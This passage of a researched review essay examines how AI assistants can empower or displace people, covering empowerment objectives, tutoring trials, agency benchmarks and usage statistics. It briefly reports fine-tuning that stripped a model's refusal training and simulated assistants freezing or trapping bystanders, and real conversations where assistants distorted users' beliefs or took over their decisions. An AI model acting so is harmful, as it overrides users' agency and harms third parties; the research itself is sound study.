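effective empowerment = expected value of Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here *aₜ* is the person's action at time *t*, *s⁺* is a future state, and γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to later steps. Oddly, under this version, someone in the room with the doors who always goes east has 0 bits of effective empowerment, however many doors are open, while someone who picks at random has 2 bits.

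Myers and colleagues tested their assistant in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points with the trained assistant, 69 with one that moved at random and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. In a ring-shaped kitchen the gain was small, from 6.0 with the random assistant to 8.4 with the trained one. The trained assistant learned to follow its partner's lead, for instance by waiting until the partner had put an onion in a pot before adding its own. All the partners were simulated. Myers and colleagues also prove that the more effectively an assistant empowers people, the higher the minimum average reward they are guaranteed, if their possible goals are spread evenly over all states and they can eventually reach every state. Real goals are not spread so evenly. In the paper's example, a couple decide to have a child, which leaves them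 fewer choices of holiday, and an assistant that maximised their options might try to stop them from having one.

### Stopping where the choices begin

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models with a simpler rule. Much of a program is boilerplate, routine code that anyone could predict from what comes before. Typing it gives a programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant should write the boilerplate and stop when the next words become hard to predict.

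To train such an assistant, the researchers took finished programs, cut each one at a random point and used a language model to estimate the probability of the text after the cut. They then trained the assistant to write the longest stretch of that text whose combined probability stayed above a threshold of 2^−η. In their simulations they set η to 0.32, which gives a threshold of about 0.80. Suppose the next four tokens, or pieces of words, have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30. The first three have a combined probability of 0.92, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.28, which is below the threshold. The assistant therefore learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

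The connection to the formula is that the next word's influence on the rest of the program can't exceed the uncertainty about that word:

I(next word; later text | text so far) ≤ H(next word | text so far)

So predictable words have little influence in this sense. Unpredictable words may have little too, since a variable's name can be hard to guess and make no difference. The rule can also miss choices that matter. For example, if most programmers copy the same security flaw, an assistant that fills in whatever is predictable will copy it for them.

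In the first test, one language model played the programmer and a smaller one assisted it on 554 competition problems. With one pair of models, the simulated programmer solved 17.6 per cent of the problems with the trained assistant and 7.0 per cent with the best alternative version of the same assistant.

In the second test, 18 people each worked on one of two short Python problems. They worked alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in a random order hidden from them and the researcher. One assistant had the new training, with a looser threshold. The other was the same model without that training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens.

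| | Trained to stop at choices | Untrained, with a length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These averages imply that each participant accepted roughly 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other, and the trained assistant's suggestions were about half as long. So people preferred the assistant that wrote less of their program. This is good evidence that post-training can make a language model leave more of the work to its user, and that users may like the result. But the sample was small, the puzzles were short, and we can't tell from preferences and keystrokes whether anyone understood their program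 better.

The rule also depends on how well the model predicts people. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the rule to agents, which would take an action whenever the person would predictably have taken it. With a fixed threshold, a model that predicts people better will take more actions for them.

### Asking before answering

Ellis and colleagues avoided clarifying questions because they interrupt the user. Wu and colleagues trained a model to ask them. In their method, the reward for a reply depends on how the conversation goes afterwards. The model writes a possible reply, and a second language model plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a turn or two. The program then scores the whole conversation and averages the scores over several such continuations:

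score = task success − penalty for length + rating for interactivity

Task success measures how closely the final result matches a reference solution. A language model rates interactivity. Wu and colleagues compared one of Meta's Llama models, the same model instructed to ask questions, and several versions trained with their method. The figures below are for the most interactive trained version.

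| Test with simulated users | Untrained | Told to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of document to target (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when editing documents (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

In a study of 201 people hired online to write a blog post, story or personal statement, those using the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and took 10.4 per cent less time than those using the untrained one. One participant praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of". A third model, which had only been told to ask questions, was the slowest, and one user complained that it kept repeating them. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent, but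 it answered only 72 per cent of clear questions directly, down from 90 per cent.

CollabLLM serves users better and gives them more say over the result, but it doesn't give them a larger share of the work. Its reward depends partly on how close the final product comes to the reference. Asking good questions would also be useful to an AI agent that asks them all at the end of the workday and then works alone overnight. So some progress on this kind of training would also improve human-replacing AI.

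Both projects also used language models to simulate people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) calls this the common practice in such training and examines how the choice of simulated user affects how well an assistant works with real people. An assistant trained only with patient, articulate users may do badly with someone who is tired or doesn't know what to ask for.

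### One person's gain and another's loss

An assistant that gives its user more control can take control from somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't find one. The assistant's objective doesn't include the team's needs, so it can harm the team without intending to.

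The researchers tested this in 400 small simulated grids, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. In half the training runs, the assistant's reward was the user's influence. In the other half, the assistant inferred the user's goal and worked toward it. The researchers counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

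| What the assistant could do | Grids with a disempowered bystander: reward for user's influence | Grids with a disempowered bystander: reward for serving user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach, and sometimes it left a trapped bystander in a corner because freeing them did nothing for the user. The two objectives differed most when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant serving the user's goal froze the bystander whenever they got in the way. One that maximised the user's influence had less reason to, probably because it already modelled the bystander as moving at random. So an empowerment objective can harm third parties less than an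 objective of completing the user's task, though it still harmed them in more than a quarter of the grids.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the combined influence of both people. In 106 grids where the first kind of assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's influence in 52 per cent and did not change it significantly in the rest. The user reached fewer goals with the new assistant. These are toy worlds with simulated people, and the percentages show how often bystanders lost influence but not how much. But the trade-off probably exists wherever people compete for something scarce, such as meeting rooms, customers or jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises a larger version of this concern, that tools which help each user can weaken people as a group.

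Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective for many people from the start. They measure a person's power by the number of goals the person could reach:

power = log₂ Σ V(g)²

*V(g)* is the probability that the person would achieve goal *g* if they had that goal, given their habits, their likely mistakes and what others do. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable choices. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power, while someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Because the measure accounts for human limitations, an assistant can raise its score by explaining things clearly or by committing to a fixed response to a command.

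In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the same two researchers derive most of the formulas from stated principles, including one that favours moving power from stronger to weaker people. In the simplest case, the combined power of a group is:

group power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−power of each person)

Two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the total number of bits is the same, but the score falls to about −0.09. An assistant that followed this rule would have little reason to make a powerful user more powerful at someone else's expense.

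Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper is theoretical, and they leave large-scale tests to a companion paper. Their assistant would need a good model of how the world works and how people behave in it, which is much harder to build outside a grid world. Somebody would also have to decide which goals to count. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) is an attempt to connect this kind of measure with the older one based on mutual information.

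### A research agenda for collaboration

Unger and Narayanan think that AI for collaboration needs different engineering as well as different rewards. They propose, among other things, "white-box" agents that would show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties so that people could step in partway through a job. A model trained on a thousand finished Renaissance paintings might produce another in the same style, but it couldn't take a student through the sketches and revisions because its training data included none. Software is unusual in having huge public archives of how programs developed, and law, medicine and many sciences have nothing comparable. Unger and Narayanan want every profession to have an equivalent of the readable source code that was missing from their thought experiment about coding agents.

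Their second proposal is to build agents fast enough to work with in real time. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, you would at best be delegating to them rather than having a conversation.

These proposals do better on the advancement test than general improvements in ability. Cutting an agent's reply time from 20 seconds to two helps someone who is thinking aloud with it a lot, but does little for someone who leaves it to work overnight. Readable steps are also more useful to a person who wants to change them than to one who only wants the result. But the separation is incomplete, because a faster agent can also finish more jobs unattended, a supervising program can read the steps as well as a person can, and companies can use the same records of professional work to train replacements.

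Developers also need a way to tell whether such work succeeds. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that the field usually considers a problem solved when an AI working alone beats a human working alone, which steers research towards replacing people. They want developers to report how well people perform with a model as well as how well the model performs by itself. They cite a 2021 finding by Gagan Bansal and colleagues that the most accurate AI doesn't always produce the best results when people work with it, because they may find it harder to predict when it will be wrong.

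Kulveit and colleagues suggest a first trial using real problems from open-source software projects under four conditions: a human alone, an AI alone, a human and an AI working at the same time, and a human and an AI taking turns. They would measure the quality and speed of the work, and how often participants were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also test participants without AI before and after the trial to see whether their skills had changed. Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic proposed something similar in a talk, *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, and also suggested measuring how easily people can take back control after delegating it.

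A company can run an automated test on every new version of a model overnight, while a study with people requires recruitment, ethical approval and weeks of work, and its results vary with the participants' skill. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore use automated tests for basic abilities, simulated people for quick comparisons, and real participants only for systems close to release. They acknowledge that current simulations probably understate human fatigue, emotion and bias.

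Testing the AI alone is essential because a high team score could reflect a strong AI. If the team beats the AI alone, the person is contributing something the employer would lose by replacing them. Developers who trained models to widen that margin would be working on empowerment, which doesn't automatically improve as models become more capable. But the margin can also shrink when the AI gets better at working alone, even if the people are as good as before.

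### How easily the training comes off

A model trained to collaborate may not stay collaborative. Wu and colleagues trained theirs with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small set of numbers to it, so whoever runs the model can leave those numbers out and get the original back. Ellis and colleagues changed their models with a single pass through at most about 4,000 short examples, and somebody could presumably train them to write long completions again with similar effort. Anyone can also download the original models that both teams started from.

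Further training has undone stronger tendencies than leaving choices to the user. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten examples, for less than 20 cents, and undid much of its training to refuse harmful requests. Refusing such requests is a different tendency, but developers also create it through post-training, and they guard it much more carefully.

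An instruction could often shift a model between involving people and finishing tasks for them, without retraining. In Wu and colleagues' document test, telling the untrained model to ask questions raised its interactivity from 46 to 62, so telling a trained model to finish the job without asking would probably lower its interactivity somewhat. The research is also easy to repurpose. Myers and colleagues point out that changing one sign in their objective would produce an assistant that minimises a person's influence, which someone might use against political opponents.

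So post-training does poorly on the persistence test when the person who wants to undo it controls the model. It does better when people can reach the model only through a company's website, since the company can keep the training in place and write the main instructions. Even then, the user can ask for the whole essay. A model trained to respect people's choices has no clear reason to refuse, because the user chose to have the essay written.

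## How much do product design and default settings change the effect on users?

A company can change how an assistant affects people without retraining the model, by rewriting the assistant's instructions or changing its default settings. The effect can be large. In the best experiment so far, students who practised with one chatbot did worse in a later exam, while students who practised with another chatbot built on the same model did not. But those students couldn't switch chatbots, as most people can, so the effect may be different outside the experiment.

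### One model, two chatbots

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. During practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes, while others also had one of two chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The school had assigned students to classes at random, so the groups were comparable.

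The plain chatbot's instructions contained the current problem and told the model to act as a tutor. The other chatbot's instructions told the model to give hints without revealing the answer, and included correct solutions, common mistakes and teachers' advice on responding to those mistakes. Scores in the table below are out of 100. The chatbot columns add each chatbot's estimated effect to the average for classes without AI.

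| | Textbook and notes | Plain chatbot | Hint-giving tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam score, without AI | 32 | 27 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The hint-giving tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and left exam scores almost unchanged, so it prevented the harm, but its users learned no more than students with a textbook. The tutor's users still thought they had done better in the exam, and the plain chatbot's users didn't notice that they had done worse. Students who choose an assistant by how much they feel they are learning may well choose the wrong one.

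The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in their willingness to give answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving answers. When the researchers repeatedly asked the plain chatbot for the answer to each problem, it was right only 51 per cent of the time, and its mistakes might have misled the students. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tested whether students did worse on exam problems when the chatbot tended to get the matching practice problem wrong. It found no clear effect for errors of logic, the most common kind, and only a weak one for errors in arithmetic. The students' most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?", so the researchers concluded that most of the harm came from missed practice.

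### What later trials found

A later experiment, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), supports that conclusion. The researchers gave American adults a series of fraction problems. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, supplied with the correct solutions so that bad answers couldn't explain any harm. After 11 problems the assistant disappeared without warning, and they had to solve three more alone. They solved 71 per cent of these, compared with 77 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but its rules for excluding weak participants probably exaggerated the difference.

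Everyone in the AI group had the same assistant, but they used it differently. About 61 per cent said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. The two groups of users had scored similarly on an earlier test, but they chose how to use the assistant, so the hint-seekers may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about learning fractions.

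An unrestricted chatbot can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, and the gain persisted a week later. They spent less of their time writing and more looking for information. The results may differ because the Turkish students were practising methods their teachers had already explained, while the undergraduates still needed the explanations.

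Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews these trials and distinguishes how a company designs an assistant from how much of the thinking the user does. A user can click through hints without thinking, or check a finished answer line by line. Many trials compare people with and without AI, but only three in Fan's review, including the Turkish experiment, randomly assigned people to different designs or kinds of feedback. In another, with 329 students, AI feedback that told students what to fix roughly tripled the odds that they would revise their work, compared with feedback that only prompted them to reflect. A mixture of the two worked best, and beginners who received only questions often didn't know what to do with them. In the third, 968 people practised empathetic conversation while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by about one standard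 deviation on most measures.

So withholding help doesn't reliably make a product more empowering. The product has to leave people the part of the task they need to practise, and give them enough help to get through it. A stronger model may not make much difference to how much people learn. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning between studies that used different model versions, although GPT-4 reasons better than GPT-3.5. It also found no significant difference between platforms, perhaps because the common ones are so alike.

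### Six ways to use one assistant

Adults learning on the job show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, could produce the correct solution whenever they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

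The programmers with the assistant scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz and were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without the assistant had run into more errors and fixed them. This is a problem if programmers are expected to supervise AI, because supervising it requires finding errors.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant into six groups.

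| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
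| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny and self-selected, so the exact scores mean little. But the scores varied strikingly among people who had the same assistant, tasks and deadline. The two people with the highest scores worked almost exactly like those who delegated everything, except that they then asked the assistant about the code it had written. An employer who looked only at the finished programs might not notice any difference between them.

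Product design could influence which of these habits people develop. Some participants spent several minutes writing a single question and rereading the instructions, and Shen and Tamkin suspect this effort helped them learn. The researchers expect larger losses with tools that complete code automatically or act as agents, because those tools don't require users to work out what to ask.

### Tools built to automate

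Some tools are hard to use well, even for an expert who wants to stay involved. Autor, an economist at MIT, and Manyika, a senior executive at Google, argue in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) that AI can either automate a particular task or collaborate with an expert on it, but not both at once. They accept automation that works, such as an automatic gearbox, but worry about tools that are meant to do a whole job and can't quite do it. An expert then has to step in, using a tool that wasn't designed to help them.

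Autor and Manyika's main example is CheXpert, an AI tool that reads chest X-rays. In a 2024 study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues at MIT, the tool did better than two thirds of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They often overruled confident predictions, and deferred to uncertain ones when their own judgment was better. Autor and Manyika blame the tool's design. CheXpert couldn't discuss its predictions, so a radiologist who disagreed could only choose between its guess and their own. It also had no access to the medical histories and conversations that radiologists rely on in addition to the X-rays.

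The study supports only part of this argument. Autor and Manyika write that the radiologists' accuracy declined, but the passage they quote reports only that it didn't improve on average. They also don't compare CheXpert with a tool designed for collaboration, so the case can't show that a different design would have done better. Teaching radiologists when to trust the software might have helped too.

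Their aviation example comes closer to a comparison of designs. In 2009 the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze over and the autopilot switched itself off. The startled crew had little recent practice at flying by hand, and they lost control and crashed, although the aircraft could still fly. A head-up display, by contrast, keeps the pilot flying and projects the plane's speed, direction and pitch onto a transparent screen in front of them. If the display fails during a landing, the pilot already has the controls. Airlines have found that planes suffer fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when the plane lands automatically. The landing conditions may have differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a system can leave the pilot more to do and still produce a better result.

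A general model has an advantage over CheXpert because users can ask it to explain its answer and can tell it what it missed. Whether the model encourages such exchanges or just gives an answer depends on how its developer trained and instructed it.

### How assistants behave by default

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured some of these tendencies in 25 models. It used one language model to write 500 test messages for each of six behaviours, and another to grade the replies. A reply starts with ten points and loses some for each fault. On the learning tests, for instance, a reply loses seven points for giving away the final answer.

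| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects a user's unusual priorities | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a choice such as quitting a job to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
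| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The low learning score is surprising because the simulated users explicitly asked for guidance without the answer. Models typically explained the topic in detail and then gave the answer anyway.

Models from different companies behaved quite differently. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 42.5 for Google's, 30.3 for Meta's, 26.1 for OpenAI's and 17.8 for xAI's. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting unusual priorities, with 25.1 per cent compared with 56.2 for Meta's. In the tests of unusual priorities, a user might care more about palindromes than money, and a model lost points for steering them back towards money. Models from the same company could also differ greatly. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8 per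 cent on leaving decisions to the user, while its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5.

More capable models didn't consistently support agency better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent on social boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. On clarifying questions, however, twelve older models scored below 10 per cent, while the newer GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62 and 81 per cent. These changes suggest that the behaviours depend heavily on developers' choices, and that the same app may behave differently after an update. The published scores stop at models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to the assistants people use at the end of 2026.

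The benchmark also depends on a particular view of agency. An experienced user may prefer a quick answer based on a sensible guess rather than a clarifying question, and some people want an AI companion. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to grade a sample of replies, their grades agreed only weakly. Each test is also a single message, while many of the more worrying cases develop over long conversations.

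### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the team used Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them. They looked for three kinds of risk:

- The assistant might distort a user's picture of reality, for example by confirming that relatives and government agencies are conspiring against them.
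- The user might hand over moral judgments, such as whether a partner is abusive.
- The user might hand over personal actions, such as deciding what to write to a partner and when to send it.

The researchers define disempowerment more narrowly than loss of agency in general. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS has lost a skill but, by this definition, has not been disempowered.

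Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations (about one in 1,300). At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still produce about 76,000 such cases. The risks of using the same assistant also varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

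In many of the conversations about personal actions, the assistant wrote complete messages, sometimes with instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending. Users usually asked for this. They sent the messages with few changes and came back for the next one. The study's figures mostly measure potential harm, since the researchers could rarely see what happened next. They found signs that users had acted on a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Both are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice don't always return to tell the assistant.

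The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have acted on a false belief, perhaps because they still believed it. But ratings were well below average when users had sent a message or done something else that went against their values. Some of them wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. So users can give an assistant a low rating for taking over, but often only after they have been harmed.

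These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and each covers a whole conversation, so the study can't show that users preferred the risky replies to some alternative. To test for a bias in training, Sharma and colleagues used a preference model, which developers use during training to score replies by how much people are likely to like them. The model chose among several replies to each of 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over. Choosing the highest-scoring replies changed the share of disempowering ones little.

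### Learning modes

Commercial assistants now offer modes that resemble the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish experiment. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. At launch it was a set of custom instructions, according to Tom's Guide's *New ChatGPT Study Mode promises to revolutionize how we learn*, so the company hadn't trained a separate model for it. ChatGPT's default was closer to the experiment's plain chatbot, because users had to select "Study and learn" to turn the mode on, and they could turn it off at any point in a conversation. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI gave parents and schools no way to require study mode, though the company said it might add one later.

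Google's Gemini has a feature called Guided Learning, which is similar to OpenAI's study mode. There seem to be no public figures on how many people use either mode, or how often they switch it off halfway through a problem. OpenAI also said it planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked best. That would make it harder to switch off, although a student could still ask for the answer.

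Schools can make the choice for their students. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in Sierra Leone in which maths classes used Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, so students used it at scheduled times. But teachers don't always choose strict settings. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) examined instructions teachers wrote for classroom chatbots in a pilot. Only 29.8 per cent of the instructions restricted what the chatbot could do, and 19.6 per cent prohibited direct answers. The teachers knew that the platform already configured the model to act as a tutor, which may be why so few added rules of their own.

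Strict settings can also drive students away. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), 132 students in an introductory programming course each used one of four AI teaching assistants. The lowest-rated assistant taught by asking questions and had full information about the students' work, and students felt it gave them less support in completing their tasks. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a similar tutor that an instructor built for a class of about 15. It worked very well for students who were willing to engage with it but was useless for those who just wanted the answer, because an ordinary chatbot was "two browser tabs away".

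Even explicit rules may not stop people from using a more convenient tool. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the programmers asked to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. The researchers solved the problem only by moving to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens. In the Turkish experiment, a teacher and another member of staff stayed in each room to make sure nobody opened other websites.

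### How far a default can reach

The Turkish experiment therefore shows how much effect a product can have when people can't switch to another one. A default that people can change will usually have less. Suppose a school gives all its students the hint-giving tutor, but 46 per cent of them use a plain chatbot instead, the same share that used AI as a shortcut to answers in a survey cited by *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026). In Turkey, the tutor's users scored 5 points higher in the exam than the plain chatbot's users. If the students who leave the tutor do as badly as those chatbot users, the average benefit falls from 5 points to 2.7. It might fall further, because the students who most want a shortcut would probably have gained most from the tutor.

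Defaults have the most influence on people with no strong preference. A student determined to learn can ask a plain chatbot for hints, and one determined to get the answer will find it somewhere. Many others will use whatever appears when they open the app. No trial described here measured how many students do this. Researchers could find out by turning a learning mode on for some students and off for others, letting everyone change the setting, and testing them all without AI a few weeks later.

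Even so, this kind of product work is a cheap way to favour empowering AI, and it advances replacing AI less than most model research does. A rule about when to give a hint is little help to an agent that does the homework itself. But some parts of a good tutor are useful outside tutoring. The correct solutions in the Turkish tutor's instructions, for example, would also have improved the plain chatbot's answers.

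Vendors still have reasons to make the finished answer their default. A finished answer can be judged immediately, both by users and by the scoring methods in ordinary training, but the Turkish students couldn't tell how much they had learned. A company whose assistant holds back finished answers also risks losing users to a competitor. This pressure is weaker when taking part in the work gets users a better result right away, as it did in two studies. Most of the programmers in Ellis and colleagues' study preferred the assistant that wrote less of their code, and the writers in Wu and colleagues' study were happier with the one that asked questions.

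The pressure may also be weaker when someone other than the user chooses the product. A school that buys an assistant for its students has reason to care about their exam results, even if the students would rather just get the answers. But an employer who buys one for its programmers may care more about this month's output than about whether they can still find errors next year.

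## How are the same models used in practice, and do product labels show it?

People use the same models both to get help (augmentation) and to hand over work (automation). In Anthropic's chat app, the split has been fairly even since early 2025, while businesses that connect their own software to the models mostly hand work over. The exact shares depend on how researchers sort the conversations, and reclassifying a single category can turn a small majority for automation into a large one for augmentation. Product names are a poor guide to how people use the models. A buyer can learn more from a product's design, how the vendor charges for it and how an employer organises work around it.

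### Five kinds of conversation

The Anthropic Economic Index is one of the most detailed public records of how people use a general model. Anthropic started it in February 2025 and has updated it every few months. For the first edition, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had a Claude model sort conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat app, into five patterns, which they then grouped as automation or augmentation.

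| Pattern | What the user does | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task | Has a document reformatted | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Reports results until the task is done | Pastes in one error message after another | Automation |
| Task iteration | Refines a piece of work with Claude | Asks for concrete metrics in a draft marketing plan | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Asks how neural networks work | Augmentation |
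| Validation | Asks for a check of their own work | Submits a database query for review | Augmentation |

The student with the history essay would be classed as "learning" when asking about the causes of a war and as "directive" when asking for the finished essay. In other cases, the groups match gains and losses of agency only loosely. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that automating a simple task can empower the person who directs the wider job. Someone who asks for an explanation and soon forgets it also still counts as augmented.

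### Chat and direct access

Programmers can also reach the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to Claude without going through the chat app. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) added API traffic to the Index in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, using data from August 2025. In a report with the same title, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for November.

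| Period | Chat: augmentation | Chat: automation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 56% | 41% | Not yet studied |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | About 75% |

The first edition gave the earliest chat figures as 57 and 43 per cent. The table uses the later version, in which some conversations fit neither group.

Automation overtook augmentation in the chat app in only one of these periods, August. Directive conversations rose from 27 per cent in January to 39 per cent in August, then fell to 32 per cent in November. Anthropic suggested that better models and growing trust explained the rise, and that new features such as memory and file creation may have encouraged people to work alongside Claude again.

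Some of the swing in the automation share may come from changes of classifier. For August, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 49 per cent of chats as automation, while the older Sonnet 3.7 labelled 45 per cent of the same chats that way. That gap of four percentage points is as large as the fall in the share between August and November, and a newer model, Sonnet 4.5, labelled the November chats. The earlier rise is better supported, because it also appeared with the older classifier.

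The gap between chat and API traffic is too large for that explanation, but it partly reflects how Anthropic collects the data. The company can analyse a whole chat, but it sees API traffic only as single requests and replies that it can't link to earlier ones, so a long exchange can look like a series of separate orders. Anthropic also can't see what happens after the customer's software receives a reply. If a sales program asks Claude to draft an email, for example, a salesperson might rewrite the draft or the program might send it straight away.

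Handing over a task is also different from handing over decisions. A request to translate a paragraph into French is almost pure automation, yet it leaves Claude little to decide. In November, API users delegated a larger share of their tasks, but chat users gave Claude more freedom to make decisions on average. Claude estimated that the API tasks would take a person 1.7 hours without AI, compared with 3.1 hours for the chat tasks.

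By February 2026, augmentation had risen slightly to 53 per cent of chats, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the automation share of API traffic had fallen sharply over the same months. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows were classified. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had come to make up a large share of API traffic, and it splits each job into many small requests that the classifier labels separately. The fall is therefore weak evidence that people had become more involved.

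The same edition found that people who had held an account for at least six months delegated less than newer users. PPC Land reports that their share of directive conversations was 8.7 percentage points lower. A year earlier, Anthropic had suggested that experienced people might automate more. Experience may not explain the difference, because early users may have been unusual from the start, and people who got little out of Claude may have left before anyone counted them.

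### The category that decides the majority

In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) reported a much larger majority for augmentation, 78.7 per cent. They used Anthropic's published data and concluded that people overwhelmingly use AI to enhance human work instead of replacing it. But they counted feedback loops as augmentation, reasoning that a person keeps refining the output, while Anthropic has counted them as automation since the first edition.

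Feedback loops made up 32.5 per cent of the interactions in Jadhav and Danve's analysis. Moving them to the other group gives:

augmentation = 78.7 − 32.5 = 46.2 per cent

automation = 21.3 + 32.5 = 53.8 per cent

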